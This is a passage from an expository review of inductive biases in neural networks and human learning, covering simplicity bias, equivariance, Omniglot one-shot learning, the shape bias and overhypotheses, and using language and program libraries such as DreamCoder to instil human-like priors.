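Rotation symmetry covers only a few of the choices a network makes between rules that fit its data. A more general candidate is simplicity bias, a preference for simple functions. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) summarises the puzzle that motivates it. Classical theory bounds a learner's error by the flexibility of its hypothesis space, and large networks are flexible enough to fit randomly assigned labels, so the theory doesn't guarantee that they will do well on new cases. They usually do when the labels are real, so something must steer them towards rules that generalise.

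Gradient descent may be one source of helpful bias. In the earlier puzzle of two numbers that sum to 2, it reaches 1 and 1 rather than 2 and 0. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested its role by replacing it with other ways of finding weights. One of their replacements draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. With few training examples, these networks were about as accurate on new cases as networks trained by gradient descent. This is good causal evidence about the optimiser's role, because only the optimiser changed while the architecture and the fit to the training data stayed the same. The evidence covers only small training sets, since the method takes far too long on large ones.

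The architecture still matters despite this result, because random weights produce some functions far more often than others, and the architecture determines which. For example, in a network with ten weights, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1, rule A might need particular values for only four weights, which disconnect the other six, while rule B needs particular values for all ten. Then 3⁶ = 729 settings produce rule A and only one produces rule B. If both rules fit the data, a random choice among the settings that fit is 729 times as likely to pick rule A, the simpler one.

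Madhow and Wang prove a result of this kind for standard deep networks with continuous weights. They assume that a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, could produce the true labels. A learner picks weights at random from all those that let a much larger network, W wide and D deep, fit the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed grows with w × d × W × D. If the small network is 10 wide and 2 deep and the large one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep, the product is 200,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. The learner also generalises when some of the labels it fits are corrupted.

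The optimiser still matters in some settings. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a deep network. It proves that randomly guessing the weights generalises worse as the network gets wider, and worse than gradient descent when the network is wide. Guessing improves as the network gets deeper.

Wilson's account of soft biases does not require choosing between these sources, because a preference for simple solutions can come from the architecture, the optimiser or a penalty on large weights. He argues that none of this is unique to neural networks, since simple linear models can also fit noise without losing much accuracy on new data.

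### Are real problems simple?

A preference for simple rules helps only if the true rules tend to be simple. The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that every labelling is equally likely, and almost no labelling has a short description. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to give yes/no labels to 1,000 images, but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one labelling in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) has a description that short. Real labels are very different, because a compact rule can often predict most of them from the images.

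Goldblum and colleagues base their reply to the theorem on this difference. They add that neural networks are also biased towards low complexity, so one learner can do well on many unrelated problems, contrary to the claim that every problem needs its own specialised learner. It is still unclear how many problems a given network's simplicity bias suits, because a rule that is short in one description language can be long in another.

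Adly's petals illustrate this. A person can describe the rule in one sentence however many petals there are, but the ordinary network, which works from a point's coordinates, needed about 3.7 times as many examples each time the number of petals doubled.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, examined how well the transformer's biases suit different tasks. They cite earlier findings that a network's simplicity bias depends mainly on its activation function, the fixed curve it applies to the numbers inside each layer. They replaced this curve, and in some tests a similar component of the attention mechanism, with a flexible one and tuned its shape on held-out data from one task. Then they froze the shape and trained new networks from scratch with the same width, depth and learning rate, which makes this a fairly direct test of the bias.

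On small algorithmic tasks, the tuned networks learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster than the standard transformer. The standard transformer fitted its nested arithmetic training data perfectly but made errors on new problems, and tuning removed these errors. It also failed to copy sequences longer than the ones it had trained on, and tuning only partly solved this.

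These gains seldom carried over when Teney and colleagues trained a network on one algorithmic task using the curves tuned for another. The exceptions were closely related tasks, such as addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many combinations did worse than the standard transformer.

Tuning helped less with language. On a collection of children's stories, the best tuned networks predicted the next token more accurately than the baseline at 11 of 12 model sizes, but usually by less than one percentage point. The gains were somewhat larger on computer code, and designs tuned for one collection of text worked about as well on others. The standard transformer therefore seems close to a good design for language and a poor one for exact procedures. Teney and colleagues think their results challenge the idea that one architecture can be best for a wide range of tasks. However, they tuned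 for one task at a time, so they have not ruled out a single design that works well across many. They also warn that the differences may vanish in much larger models.

### The bitter lesson and its limits

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing compute eventually beat methods with built-in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps early on, but it complicates a system and may limit it later, while a general method keeps improving as computers get cheaper. ConvNeXt's reversal after pretraining fits this argument, as does AlphaFold 3, a leading model of protein structure, whose designers dropped equivariance.

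Some evidence points the other way, including the molecular results of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. *Zatom-1* (2026) introduces a model of molecules and materials without built-in rotation symmetry, but reports that an equivariant version for molecules learned faster and reached higher validation scores. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, observes that equivariant networks often improve more steeply with data, but that this does not guarantee a better score on a small dataset. It also notes that these networks can be hard to train, and that people's time is often the scarcest resource.

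"General" is also a matter of degree. The standard transformer that Brehmer and colleagues used as a baseline ignores the order in which it receives the parts of a scene, and its output stage forces each object to move as a rigid body. They added the rigid-body constraint because it substantially improved performance. Their experiment thus compares a network with some built-in physics to one with more.

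Sutton's argument also depends on data continuing to grow along with compute, and many fields cannot supply enough. In fluid simulation, for example, a model may have to estimate the effect of swirls too small for the simulation's grid. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) reports that an equivariant network which used the surrounding flow had lower error than a conventional one at every dataset size tested. Built-in symmetry matters less with very large datasets, but typical datasets in this field are far smaller. When the models could see only a single point of the flow, the equivariant one did worse than ordinary ones throughout, probably because one point contains too little information for any bias to use.

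Extra computation can make up for missing built-in structure, but sometimes only in very large amounts. In *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026), networks trained on transformed copies of the data approached the accuracy of equivariant networks as training continued, but would need an extremely large number of passes through the data to match it.

Slow feedback creates a similar shortage. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, note that systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of results that each took less than a second to check. If a check takes an hour, as some chemical syntheses do, a million checks in a row take 114 years. The chance of at least one success in M independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^M, where p is each attempt's chance of success. With 100 attempts, this is about 10% if p is 0.1%, and about 87% if expert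 knowledge raises p to 2%.

One method uses a language model to write fast code for graphics chips, where each check takes minutes. The model works in stages, as a human programmer would, first making the code run, then making it correct and then making it fast. This method outperformed existing ones with models of several sizes. Running many checks in parallel would reduce its advantage, and its built-in bias guides a search for one solution instead of helping a network generalise from examples.

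A learner with few labelled examples may still have pretrained on millions of related cases. Across nine image collections, Hölzl and colleagues found that equivariance tended to help most where pretraining most helped an ordinary network, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This suggests that the two partly substitute for each other. Where plenty of related data exists, as it does for everyday photographs, pretraining may provide most of the benefit of a built-in symmetry. For turbulence or a slow laboratory process, there may be no comparable data to pretrain on, so the choice of architecture matters more.

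## Which biases let people learn from one or a few examples, and do networks share them?

People often learn a new category from very little data. Researchers have studied which biases make this possible and whether networks share them, often using Omniglot, the collection of handwritten characters mentioned earlier.

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) introduced the original test. A person sees one drawing of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet and must find the same character among 20 from that alphabet, drawn by someone else. Guessing gives an error rate of 95%. Forty people had an error rate of 4.5%, which probably understates their ability, since they answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. Choosing the closest image by a simple distance measure gave an error rate of 38.8%.

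The researchers also built a model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), that represents a character as a short program for drawing it.

1. Before the test, BPL studies 964 characters from 30 other alphabets, including recordings of the pen's movements. It learns which short movements are common, how many strokes characters tend to have, how strokes join, and how much drawings of the same character vary.
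2. Given one image of a new character, it proposes many ways a pen could have produced the ink, with different numbers, orders and directions of strokes.
3. It scores each proposal by how plausible the strokes are, given the other alphabets, and how well they reproduce the image. It then adjusts the most promising ones and keeps a few of the best.
4. To compare the character with another drawing, it refits these programs to that drawing, allowing the strokes to shift and wobble by a normal amount. The better the fit, the more likely the two drawings show the same character.

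BPL's error rate was 3.3%. It rose to 11.0% when the researchers removed what the model had learned about variation between drawings, and to 14.0% when they allowed only one stroke per character, so both parts of its bias contributed to its accuracy. The best neural network of the time had an error rate of 8.0%, and a standard convolutional network had one of 13.5%.

### Omniglot since 2015

Many later networks reported lower error rates, but often on an easier test. In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) explain that researchers had begun to mix characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and to create extra training characters by rotating existing ones. Snell and colleagues' prototypical networks had an error rate of 4.0% on this version and 13.7% on the original.

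Polis and Ilin later built a network that compares two drawings part by part, using the attention mechanism of transformers (*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, 2021). Its error rate on the original test without extra characters was 2.5%. It made no errors when it could assume that each of the 20 test drawings showed a different character, and so rule out answers by elimination.

The differences are much larger when the learner has seen only five other alphabets, which is closer to most people's experience.

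| Learner | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Attention network | 2.5% | 21.0% |
| Attention network, with rotated characters added | 1.8% | 4.9% |

BPL's strong bias, like convolution and built-in symmetry, helped most when training data were scarce. BPL had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from pen recordings, while these networks received only images.

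In *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, Zou and Kurtz (2024) tested how well a simple bias works without learning from other alphabets. Their method describes the ink of a single drawing as ten overlapping blobs and compares drawings by how well their blobs overlap. Its error rate on the original test was 29.0%, lower than the 38.8% of the simple distance measure but much higher than people's.

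Omniglot's five tasks are classifying characters, splitting them into strokes, drawing new examples of them, inventing new characters in the style of a given alphabet, and inventing new characters without one. In the 2015 study, judges who compared people's new examples with BPL's identified the machine 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, replaced some of BPL's fixed assumptions with neural networks and attempted four of the five tasks with one model. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) points out a weakness in the drawing tests. The people who drew Omniglot's characters were told to copy an example as accurately as possible, so their drawings show little of the variety that people can produce.

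According to *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026), researchers now consider the usual classification test saturated, so minor differences between models mean little.

### The shape bias and overhypotheses

Young children have a bias that suits the names of objects, as BPL's biases suit handwriting. It is called the shape bias. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones found that two- and three-year-olds who hear a new noun for an object extend it to other objects of the same shape, rather than the same size or texture.

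The shape bias seems to come at least partly from experience. Cacioli describes a 2002 study in which Smith and colleagues spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for categories whose members shared a shape. The children then began to apply the names of new objects to other things of the same shape, and they learned new object names outside the laboratory faster than children without the training. Because the researchers supplied the training, this is better evidence that the bias speeds up learning than a correlation between shape bias and vocabulary would be.

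Beyond the shapes of particular objects, the children had learned that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape. A belief like this about what categories are usually like is called an overhypothesis. The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the idea, which is usually illustrated with bags of marbles.

Suppose there are many large bags of marbles. Either every bag contains a single colour, black or white with equal chance, or every bag is an even mixture of the two. A person who thinks these two possibilities are equally likely draws one black marble from a new bag. The next marble from that bag is certain to be black if bags have a single colour, and has a 50% chance of being black if they are mixed, so the overall chance is 75%.

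Now suppose the person had already drawn four marbles from each of three other bags, and got four black, four white and four black. If bags have a single colour, each of these results had a probability of 1/2, and all three together 1/8. If bags are mixed, the probabilities were 1/16 and 1/4,096. The earlier draws therefore favour single-colour bags by 512 to 1. After one black marble from the new bag, the chance that the next is black is now 99.9%.

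The earlier marbles came from other bags and gave no clue to the colour of the marbles in this one. But they showed how much colour varies within a bag, which made a single example much more informative.

Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum turned the idea into a general model in 2007. In their version bags can be anywhere between uniform and mixed, and a number α, which the learner estimates from earlier bags, describes how mixed they tend to be. If the two colours are equally common overall, the chance that a second marble matches the first is

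$$\frac{1+\alpha/2}{1+\alpha}$$

This is 95% when α is 0.1 and 55% when α is 10. When a child learns words, the bags correspond to nouns and the colours to shapes. Practice on many related tasks can give a network such biases too. However, Irie and Lake (2024) wrote in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* that they knew of no successful meta-learning model trained on the kind and amount of experience that children get.

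### Do image networks prefer texture?

A network could classify most ordinary photographs by either shape or texture, because a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested which rule networks use by creating images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a boat filled with the texture of a chair. People usually named the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually named the texture. Like the unseen items in the toy world, these images show which rule a learner uses when both rules fit most of the training data.

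Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this conclusion. They raise three objections to the test.

- The textures also contained colours and pieces of outline from the original objects.
- The texture covered the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupied only part of it.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

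Burgert and colleagues instead reduced one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested 20 people and several networks on photographs from 16 categories, showing people each photograph for a fifth of a second. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping the edges.

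A standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 83% with disrupted overall shape, but only 28% with disrupted local shape. With local shape disrupted, people kept 76% and a ResNet50 with a more modern training procedure kept 62%, so the weakness comes largely from training rather than from convolution.

The experiment shows that these networks can manage without much of the texture. It does not clearly show that they depend more on shape, because the changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The two experiments also measure different things, since a network could prefer texture when it conflicts with shape and still recognise objects by shape when texture is missing. The 2019 test comes closer to measuring an inductive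 bias, but flaws in its images make the size of the texture preference uncertain.

### Does a shape bias make networks more robust?

Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on photographs redrawn in the styles of paintings, which makes texture a poor guide to the category. These networks relied more on shape and classified corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, more accurately. Many researchers concluded that the shape bias caused the improvement, but the redrawn photographs also made the training data more varied.

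Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these explanations by increasing the shape bias in another way. They trained networks on edge maps, which show outlines and no texture, and then on edge maps and photographs together. On 400 images with conflicting shape and texture, a network trained only on photographs chose the shape 63 times, compared with 144 times with redrawn photographs and 155 with edge maps. But only the redrawn photographs consistently made networks more robust to corruption.

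Training on edge maps redrawn in painting styles produced the strongest shape bias, but blending these images with the original photographs produced the greatest robustness and greatly weakened the shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that the shape bias is a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that as shape bias increased, networks usually became more robust to changes in style and less robust to noise.

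These results count against the claim that a human-like bias generally helps networks, although they concern corrupted images of familiar categories, not learning new categories from few examples. They are compatible with children benefiting from a shape bias, because shape is a good guide to the meaning of many early nouns. Other problems need other biases. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images rely more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images rely more on texture.

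### Children and a network learn the same categories

In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) directly compared children and a network on new categories. They taught six made-up categories, such as "modis", to 24 children aged five to seven. For each category, a child saw six pairs of objects, each for six seconds. The experimenter named the objects in one, three or all six of the pairs, and said only "Look at these!" for the others. The child then picked out the modis from 12 new objects.

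Size, shape or surface pattern defined each category. In easy sets, the members and non-members in a pair differed only in that feature. In hard sets, they differed in other ways too, so large and small objects might also have different shapes and colours. A ResNet-18 learned from the same kinds of pairs in 20 runs, each with a different random starting point. The table gives the scores for the easy sets.

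| Category defined by | Children, 1 labelled pair | Network, 1 labelled pair | Children, 6 labelled pairs | Network, 6 labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 96% | 80% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 100% | 90% |
| Size | 69% | 91% | 100% | 90% |

With one labelled pair, shape was among the easiest features for the children and the hardest for the network, while size was the reverse. In the hard sets, the network scored 100% on size with any number of labels, while the children scored between 48% and 62%. The children still scored high on shape, with 79% after one labelled pair and 90% after six. Extra labels helped the network but did not reliably help the children overall.

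The conditions for the children and the network were less closely matched than the design suggests. For unlabelled pairs, only the network received a signal indicating whether the two objects belonged to the same category. The children were scored on how many of the six true members they found, while the network was also scored on its answers about non-members. Each figure for the children is based on about eight of them, so small differences between cells mean little. The opposite order of difficulty for shape and size is more convincing than any particular score.

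The comparison also cannot show where the difference comes from, because the children had years of experience with objects and their names, and Qiu and Leong left tests of pretrained networks to future work. They cite an earlier study in which simple networks acquired a shape bias from a few examples and then learned more efficiently, as children do.

### Do language models learn overhypotheses?

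Cacioli tested whether a language model can learn an overhypothesis by predicting the next word, without practice tasks designed for the purpose. The training sentences used an invented vocabulary, as in "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where the last three invented words gave the object's shape, colour and texture. Each of the 32 nouns always appeared with the same shape word, but its colour and texture words varied. The 120 training runs used eight versions of the text and transformers with 3.4 to 25.6 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

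For nouns they had seen, the models always preferred the correct shape word to a wrong one. For new nouns, their accuracy in choosing between two shape words was at chance (50–52%). However, this main test gave no example of the new noun, so even a learner that knew every noun has one shape would have had to guess.

In a smaller but more informative test, Cacioli put one example of a new noun before the question, which should be enough for a learner with the overhypothesis. The example improved the average rank of the correct shape word from 5.65 to 4.28, where 1 is best, but it improved the rank almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had become more likely to repeat a word they had just seen, without linking it to the noun. A Bayesian learner like the one Kemp and colleagues designed estimated α at 0.005 from the same text, which is low enough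 for one example to determine a new noun's shape almost completely.

Two features of the experiment made the task harder for the transformers. The new nouns never appeared in training, so the models' internal representations of them were almost identical and the models could barely tell them apart. The sentences also followed only a few fixed patterns, which encourages shortcuts based on position. In one version of the text, where some nouns had a constant texture instead of a constant shape, the models were right 98–100% of the time when the sentence pattern indicated which words to use, and 14–24% of the time when they had only the noun. The study shows that a consistent regularity in the data is not enough for small transformers to learn an overhypothesis, but it leaves open whether larger models with more varied text would learn one.

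### Working out people's priors from their answers

In these studies the researchers chose a bias and tested for it. *From Priors to Predictions* (Do, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from people's answers and searches for priors that would produce them. It uses 75 puzzles from ARC, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People often give the same wrong answers to these puzzles, which suggests shared assumptions rather than random slips.

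The method represents a prior as a graph, a set of points joined by links. The points define what counts as an object, such as a single tile, a connected region of one colour or all tiles of one colour. The links define which objects can affect each other. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links, then learns the puzzle from its few examples. When the points were single tiles, each linked to its eight neighbours, the network solved 9 of the 75 puzzles, all of which had local rules such as shifting or expanding a shape.

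The rule in one harder puzzle was to turn a coloured region green if it had fewer than three tiles. The network solved the puzzle from four examples when each point in its input was a region labelled with its colour and size, with no links between points. Without the sizes, it never found the right answer and sometimes made one of the two most common human errors, recolouring only the blue regions or only the blue and grey ones. This suggests that people who made these errors were attending to colour and ignoring size.

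Do and colleagues also automated the search for a graph that reproduces a given person's answer. In a puzzle that requires rotating a pattern, a graph with links between all tiles gave the correct answer, while a graph with links only between adjacent tiles gave a common wrong answer, a mirror image. The network relied most on long diagonal links when it rotated the pattern and on short horizontal links when it reflected it, as one would expect.

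The search looks for a graph that fits a known answer, so a match shows that a prior could explain the answer, not that the person used it. In a puzzle about filling enclosed areas, the same graph for the test grid reproduced either the correct answer or a common error, depending on what the network learned from the examples. The graph also left out all the black tiles outside the enclosed areas, so the hardest part was solved before the network began to learn.

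## Can language and programs pass human abstractions to a network?

Do and colleagues used people's answers to infer priors that could have produced them. Written descriptions and short programs offer a way to move such priors into a network, because people rely on abstractions such as "line" and "corner" when they describe things. *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a network that learns to predict such descriptions also acquires people's preferences.

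### Boards that people expect

The experiment uses 4 × 4 boards in which each tile is red or white. People find some of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible boards more natural than others. Kumar and colleagues collected the natural ones without asking anyone to state a rule.

1. They started with a random board and covered one tile.
2. A participant guessed the colour of the covered tile, on the assumption that a very simple rule had produced the board.
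3. The guess became part of the board, and another participant saw the new board with a different tile covered.
4. After all 16 tiles had had a turn, the researchers recorded the board and began another round.

This is Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method, with people in place of the usual computer program. If participants share roughly the same expectations, boards that fit those expectations turn up more often. The experiment ran 100 chains of 15 rounds each with 272 participants and kept the 500 most frequent boards.

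They also needed control boards with similar statistics that did not come from people. They trained a small network to predict a covered tile on the human boards, with over 99% accuracy, and then used it in place of the participants in the chain. The human boards averaged 8.4 red tiles and the control boards 7.4, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.12). Because the chains began with random boards, unlike those in the network's training, the control boards also reflect the network's own biases.

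Each board then became a game in which the player starts with one red tile showing and tries to uncover the other red tiles while uncovering as few white ones as possible. This makes each board a few-shot problem, because the player has to guess the pattern from the first few tiles.

The artificial player, or agent, was an LSTM that learned by trial and error over a million games, all on human boards. On boards it had not seen, it did significantly better on the control boards than on the human ones (p < 0.0001), while people did significantly better on the human boards (p < 0.0001).

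The same reversal had appeared in Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, where simple rules produced chains, trees and loops on 7 × 7 boards. In one example, once people had recognised a chain, they followed it without a mistake, while the agents kept trying tiles beside it. People also did better on control boards that happened to obey one of the rules than on other control boards, but the agents did not. Meta-learning on rule-generated boards had evidently not taught the agents to use the rule as people do.

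### A second thing to predict

In the 2022 study, Kumar and colleagues gave new agents an additional objective. While playing, the agent also had to predict an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a description of the whole board. With c as a weight, the quantity that training minimises is

$$\text{game loss} + c\cdot\lVert \text{predicted embedding}-\text{actual embedding}\rVert^2$$

up to a constant factor. The embeddings came from five sources.

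- **Human descriptions.** Participants described each board in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Each board received 9 to 12 descriptions, and a pretrained language model turned each one into 768 numbers.
- **Synthetic descriptions.** A template listed the row and column of every red tile.
- **Programs.** DreamCoder, a system that writes programs, found short programs for drawing the boards. The embedding came from the network that guides its search.
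- **Programs with library learning.** The same system could also add new functions to its programming language.
- **The tiles themselves.** The agent predicted the 16 colours, as an autoencoder does.

The agents had no descriptions or programs at test time. Any benefit had to come from how the extra objective had changed their weights.

### How DreamCoder builds a library

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, designed the system to extend its own programming language as it solves tasks. It repeats three stages.

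1. It searches for a program that solves each task, trying the most probable programs first. Shorter programs count as more probable.
2. It rewrites the successful programs in equivalent forms, looks for parts that they share, and adds a shared part to the language as a new function if this shortens the library and the programs taken together. This is library learning.
3. It trains the network that guides the search, using solved tasks and new tasks made by running random programs in the enlarged language.

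The language for the boards has six commands, including "move", which moves a pen forward one tile, and "right", which turns it. Suppose the pen marks its starting tile and every tile it enters. The table shows three patterns before and after DreamCoder adds a function "side", which means "move, move, move, right".

| Pattern | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of the whole board | move ×3, right, move ×3, right, move ×3, right, move ×2 (14 steps) | side, side, side, move, move (5 steps) |
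| U shape | move ×3, right, move ×3, right, move ×3 (11 steps) | side, side, move, move, move (5 steps) |
| Right edge and bottom edge | move ×3, right, move ×3 (7 steps) | side, move, move, move (4 steps) |

The programs shrink from 32 steps to 14, and defining "side" takes 4, so the total is 18. Making the whole outline a function would add 14 steps and remove only 13, because just one pattern uses it. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) describes the general rule that a function is good when its size multiplied by the number of places it fits is large.

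A new function also changes what the system finds first. If all six commands are equally likely at each step, the 14-step outline has a probability of about 1 in 78 billion. With "side" as a seventh command, the 5-step version has a probability of 1 in 16,807. The library works as a soft bias, because the system could already draw the outline without "side". In DreamCoder's tests on lists of numbers, a typical learned sorting program had 5 function calls. The same program had 32 in the starting language, and finding it by brute force would have taken more than 10⁷² years.

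Compression works only if the patterns have something in common, so a large reduction in length is a sign of shared abstractions. Kumar and colleagues found that boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs when DreamCoder had built a library. The correlation was significantly weaker without one (p = 0.0034). In one case, a learned function drew the same figure that a participant had called a "U shape".

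### Which agents played like people

Kumar and colleagues trained 15 agents for each kind of embedding, always on human boards.

| What the agent also predicted | Better on | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | control boards | < 0.0001 |
| The tiles themselves | neither | 0.252 |
| Synthetic descriptions | control boards | 0.0016 |
| Programs without a library | human boards, but not significantly | 0.11 |
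| Programs with a library | human boards | < 0.0001 |
| Human descriptions | human boards | < 0.0001 |

The synthetic descriptions and the tiles specify a board completely, so a lack of information does not explain why they failed to produce the human pattern. The human descriptions and library programs express the same boards through reusable concepts. Predicting the representation of an ordinary network trained to fill in covered tiles improved play on both kinds of board but also failed to produce the human pattern.

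The evidence for the library's role is good but not decisive. DreamCoder ran with the same settings in both program conditions, so comparing them isolates the library's effect better than comparing human and synthetic text, which differ in many ways. However, agents trained with plain programs already leaned towards human boards. The basic language may have contained some of people's bias already, because a pen that moves from tile to tile makes connected lines easy to draw.

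The agents trained on human descriptions beat the original agents on human boards (p < 0.0001) and had the best score of any agents there. On control boards they did worse than the original agents (p = 0.021). Kumar and colleagues count this loss as part of the success because people are also worse at those boards, so "more human-like" here does not mean "better". The agents that predicted the tiles also improved on human boards (p < 0.001), but they did not become human-like. Human preferences helped most on boards that came from human preferences, as Wolpert's view of bias would predict. The experiment did not test whether these preferences help on another kind of task.

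### Do people compress the past or the future?

DreamCoder chooses functions that would have shortened the programs it has already written. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do the same. Participants built patterns on a 10 × 10 grid from a few basic shapes and operations, and could save any intermediate result as a "helper" for later patterns.

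In one experiment with 30 people, each pattern extended an earlier one. Both people and a DreamCoder-style method found helper functions nearly as good as those chosen with hindsight. In the other experiment, also with 30 people, patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden component, so a learner who anticipated the group could save the component early. Here, people's helper functions shortened the full series of programs more than those found by the DreamCoder-style method or written by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model.

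This suggests that people look for the process that generates the tasks. Hernandez Cano and colleagues did not build a model that does this, though, so their work shows where existing methods fall short but not how people do better. They also scored the helpers that participants created most often, which filters out individual mistakes and may make people look more consistent than any one person is.

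### Functions need names

A library made for a search program may not suit a language model. In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave a language model functions that a compression algorithm had extracted, under labels such as "fn_42". The model solved 76.1% of a set of text-editing tasks without the functions but only 53.2% with them. Another language model then wrote a name and a short explanation for each function, such as "vowel_regex" for one that matched any of a, e, i, o and u. With these, the first model solved 62.9% of the tasks.

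On a set of drawing tasks, the model scored 32.1% without the functions and 21.0% with them, whether or not they were named. Grand and colleagues blame misleading documentation, such as names that described how a function worked but not that it drew polygons. Their full system, which also searched systematically through possible programs, reached 49.0% on drawing and 77.1% on text editing, though its results varied a lot between runs. A language model can use an abstraction much more easily if its name connects it to concepts the model learned in pretraining.

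### Hypotheses in plain English

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) used language differently, to state the learner's hypotheses. One test was the Number Game, in which a person sees a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judges whether others belong too. The model works in four steps.

1. A language model reads the examples and proposes up to 100 concepts in English, such as "powers of two".
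2. A language model translates each concept into a short Python program, which lists the numbers from 1 to 100 that fit.
3. The learner scores each concept by multiplying its prior probability by the probability of drawing the examples at random from the concept.
4. For a new number, it adds up the normalised scores of the concepts that include it.

Of the numbers from 1 to 100, 7 are powers of two and 50 are even. The single example 16 has a probability of 1/7 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even numbers", a ratio of about 7 to 1 in favour of powers of two. With the four examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio rises to (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1. If the prior makes "even numbers" ten times as plausible, the learner slightly prefers "even numbers" after one example but prefers "powers of two" by about 260 to 1 after four.

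The learner gets its human bias from its prior over hypotheses. To build this prior, Ellis used a pretrained model to turn each English hypothesis into 384 numbers, then fitted one weight per number so that the learner's predictions matched people's judgements. With the fitted prior, the predictions closely matched held-out judgements, but the match was much worse when the hypotheses were written in Python instead of English. The human data for this game came from only eight people.

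A larger test used 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, such as "the largest blue object", with judgements from 1,596 people. The model explained 81% of the variance in people's answers, much more than GPT-4 did on its own, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. When Ellis tuned the prior for accuracy instead of agreement with people, the model slightly outperformed them but matched their answers less well, so accuracy and agreement diverged, as they had on the boards.

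A conventional program learner with 28 hand-picked logical building blocks matched people slightly less well than Ellis's model, even after about a billion search steps. It could not express "shapes with the majority colour", a concept that 16 new participants learned quickly. Ellis's model, using the prior fitted to the earlier concepts, predicted that they would learn it after two rounds of examples.

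Much of the model's ability comes from the pretrained language model that proposes the hypotheses. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pretrained networks can have entirely different biases from networks trained from scratch, such as Kumar and colleagues' agents. A language model may therefore need much less help to acquire human abstractions, but GPT-4's answers matched people's poorly, which suggests that pretraining alone was not enough in 2023.

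### Captions for vision networks

Language can also shape how a network represents photographs. In *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019) extended Snell and colleagues' prototype method with a small language model that had to produce a caption for each class from its prototype. After training, they discarded the language model and classified new images with the original method.

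| Accuracy on new tasks | No captions | Captions shape the representation | Classification through a generated caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between coloured shapes, four examples | 60.6% | 67.3% | 66.6% |
| Bird species, one example for each of five | 58.0% | 61.2% | 54.0% |

The last column shows an earlier method, which writes a caption for the new class and classifies by that caption. With few captions to learn from, it often described birds wrongly. Shaping the representation avoids this problem because the network doesn't need to produce correct sentences at test time.

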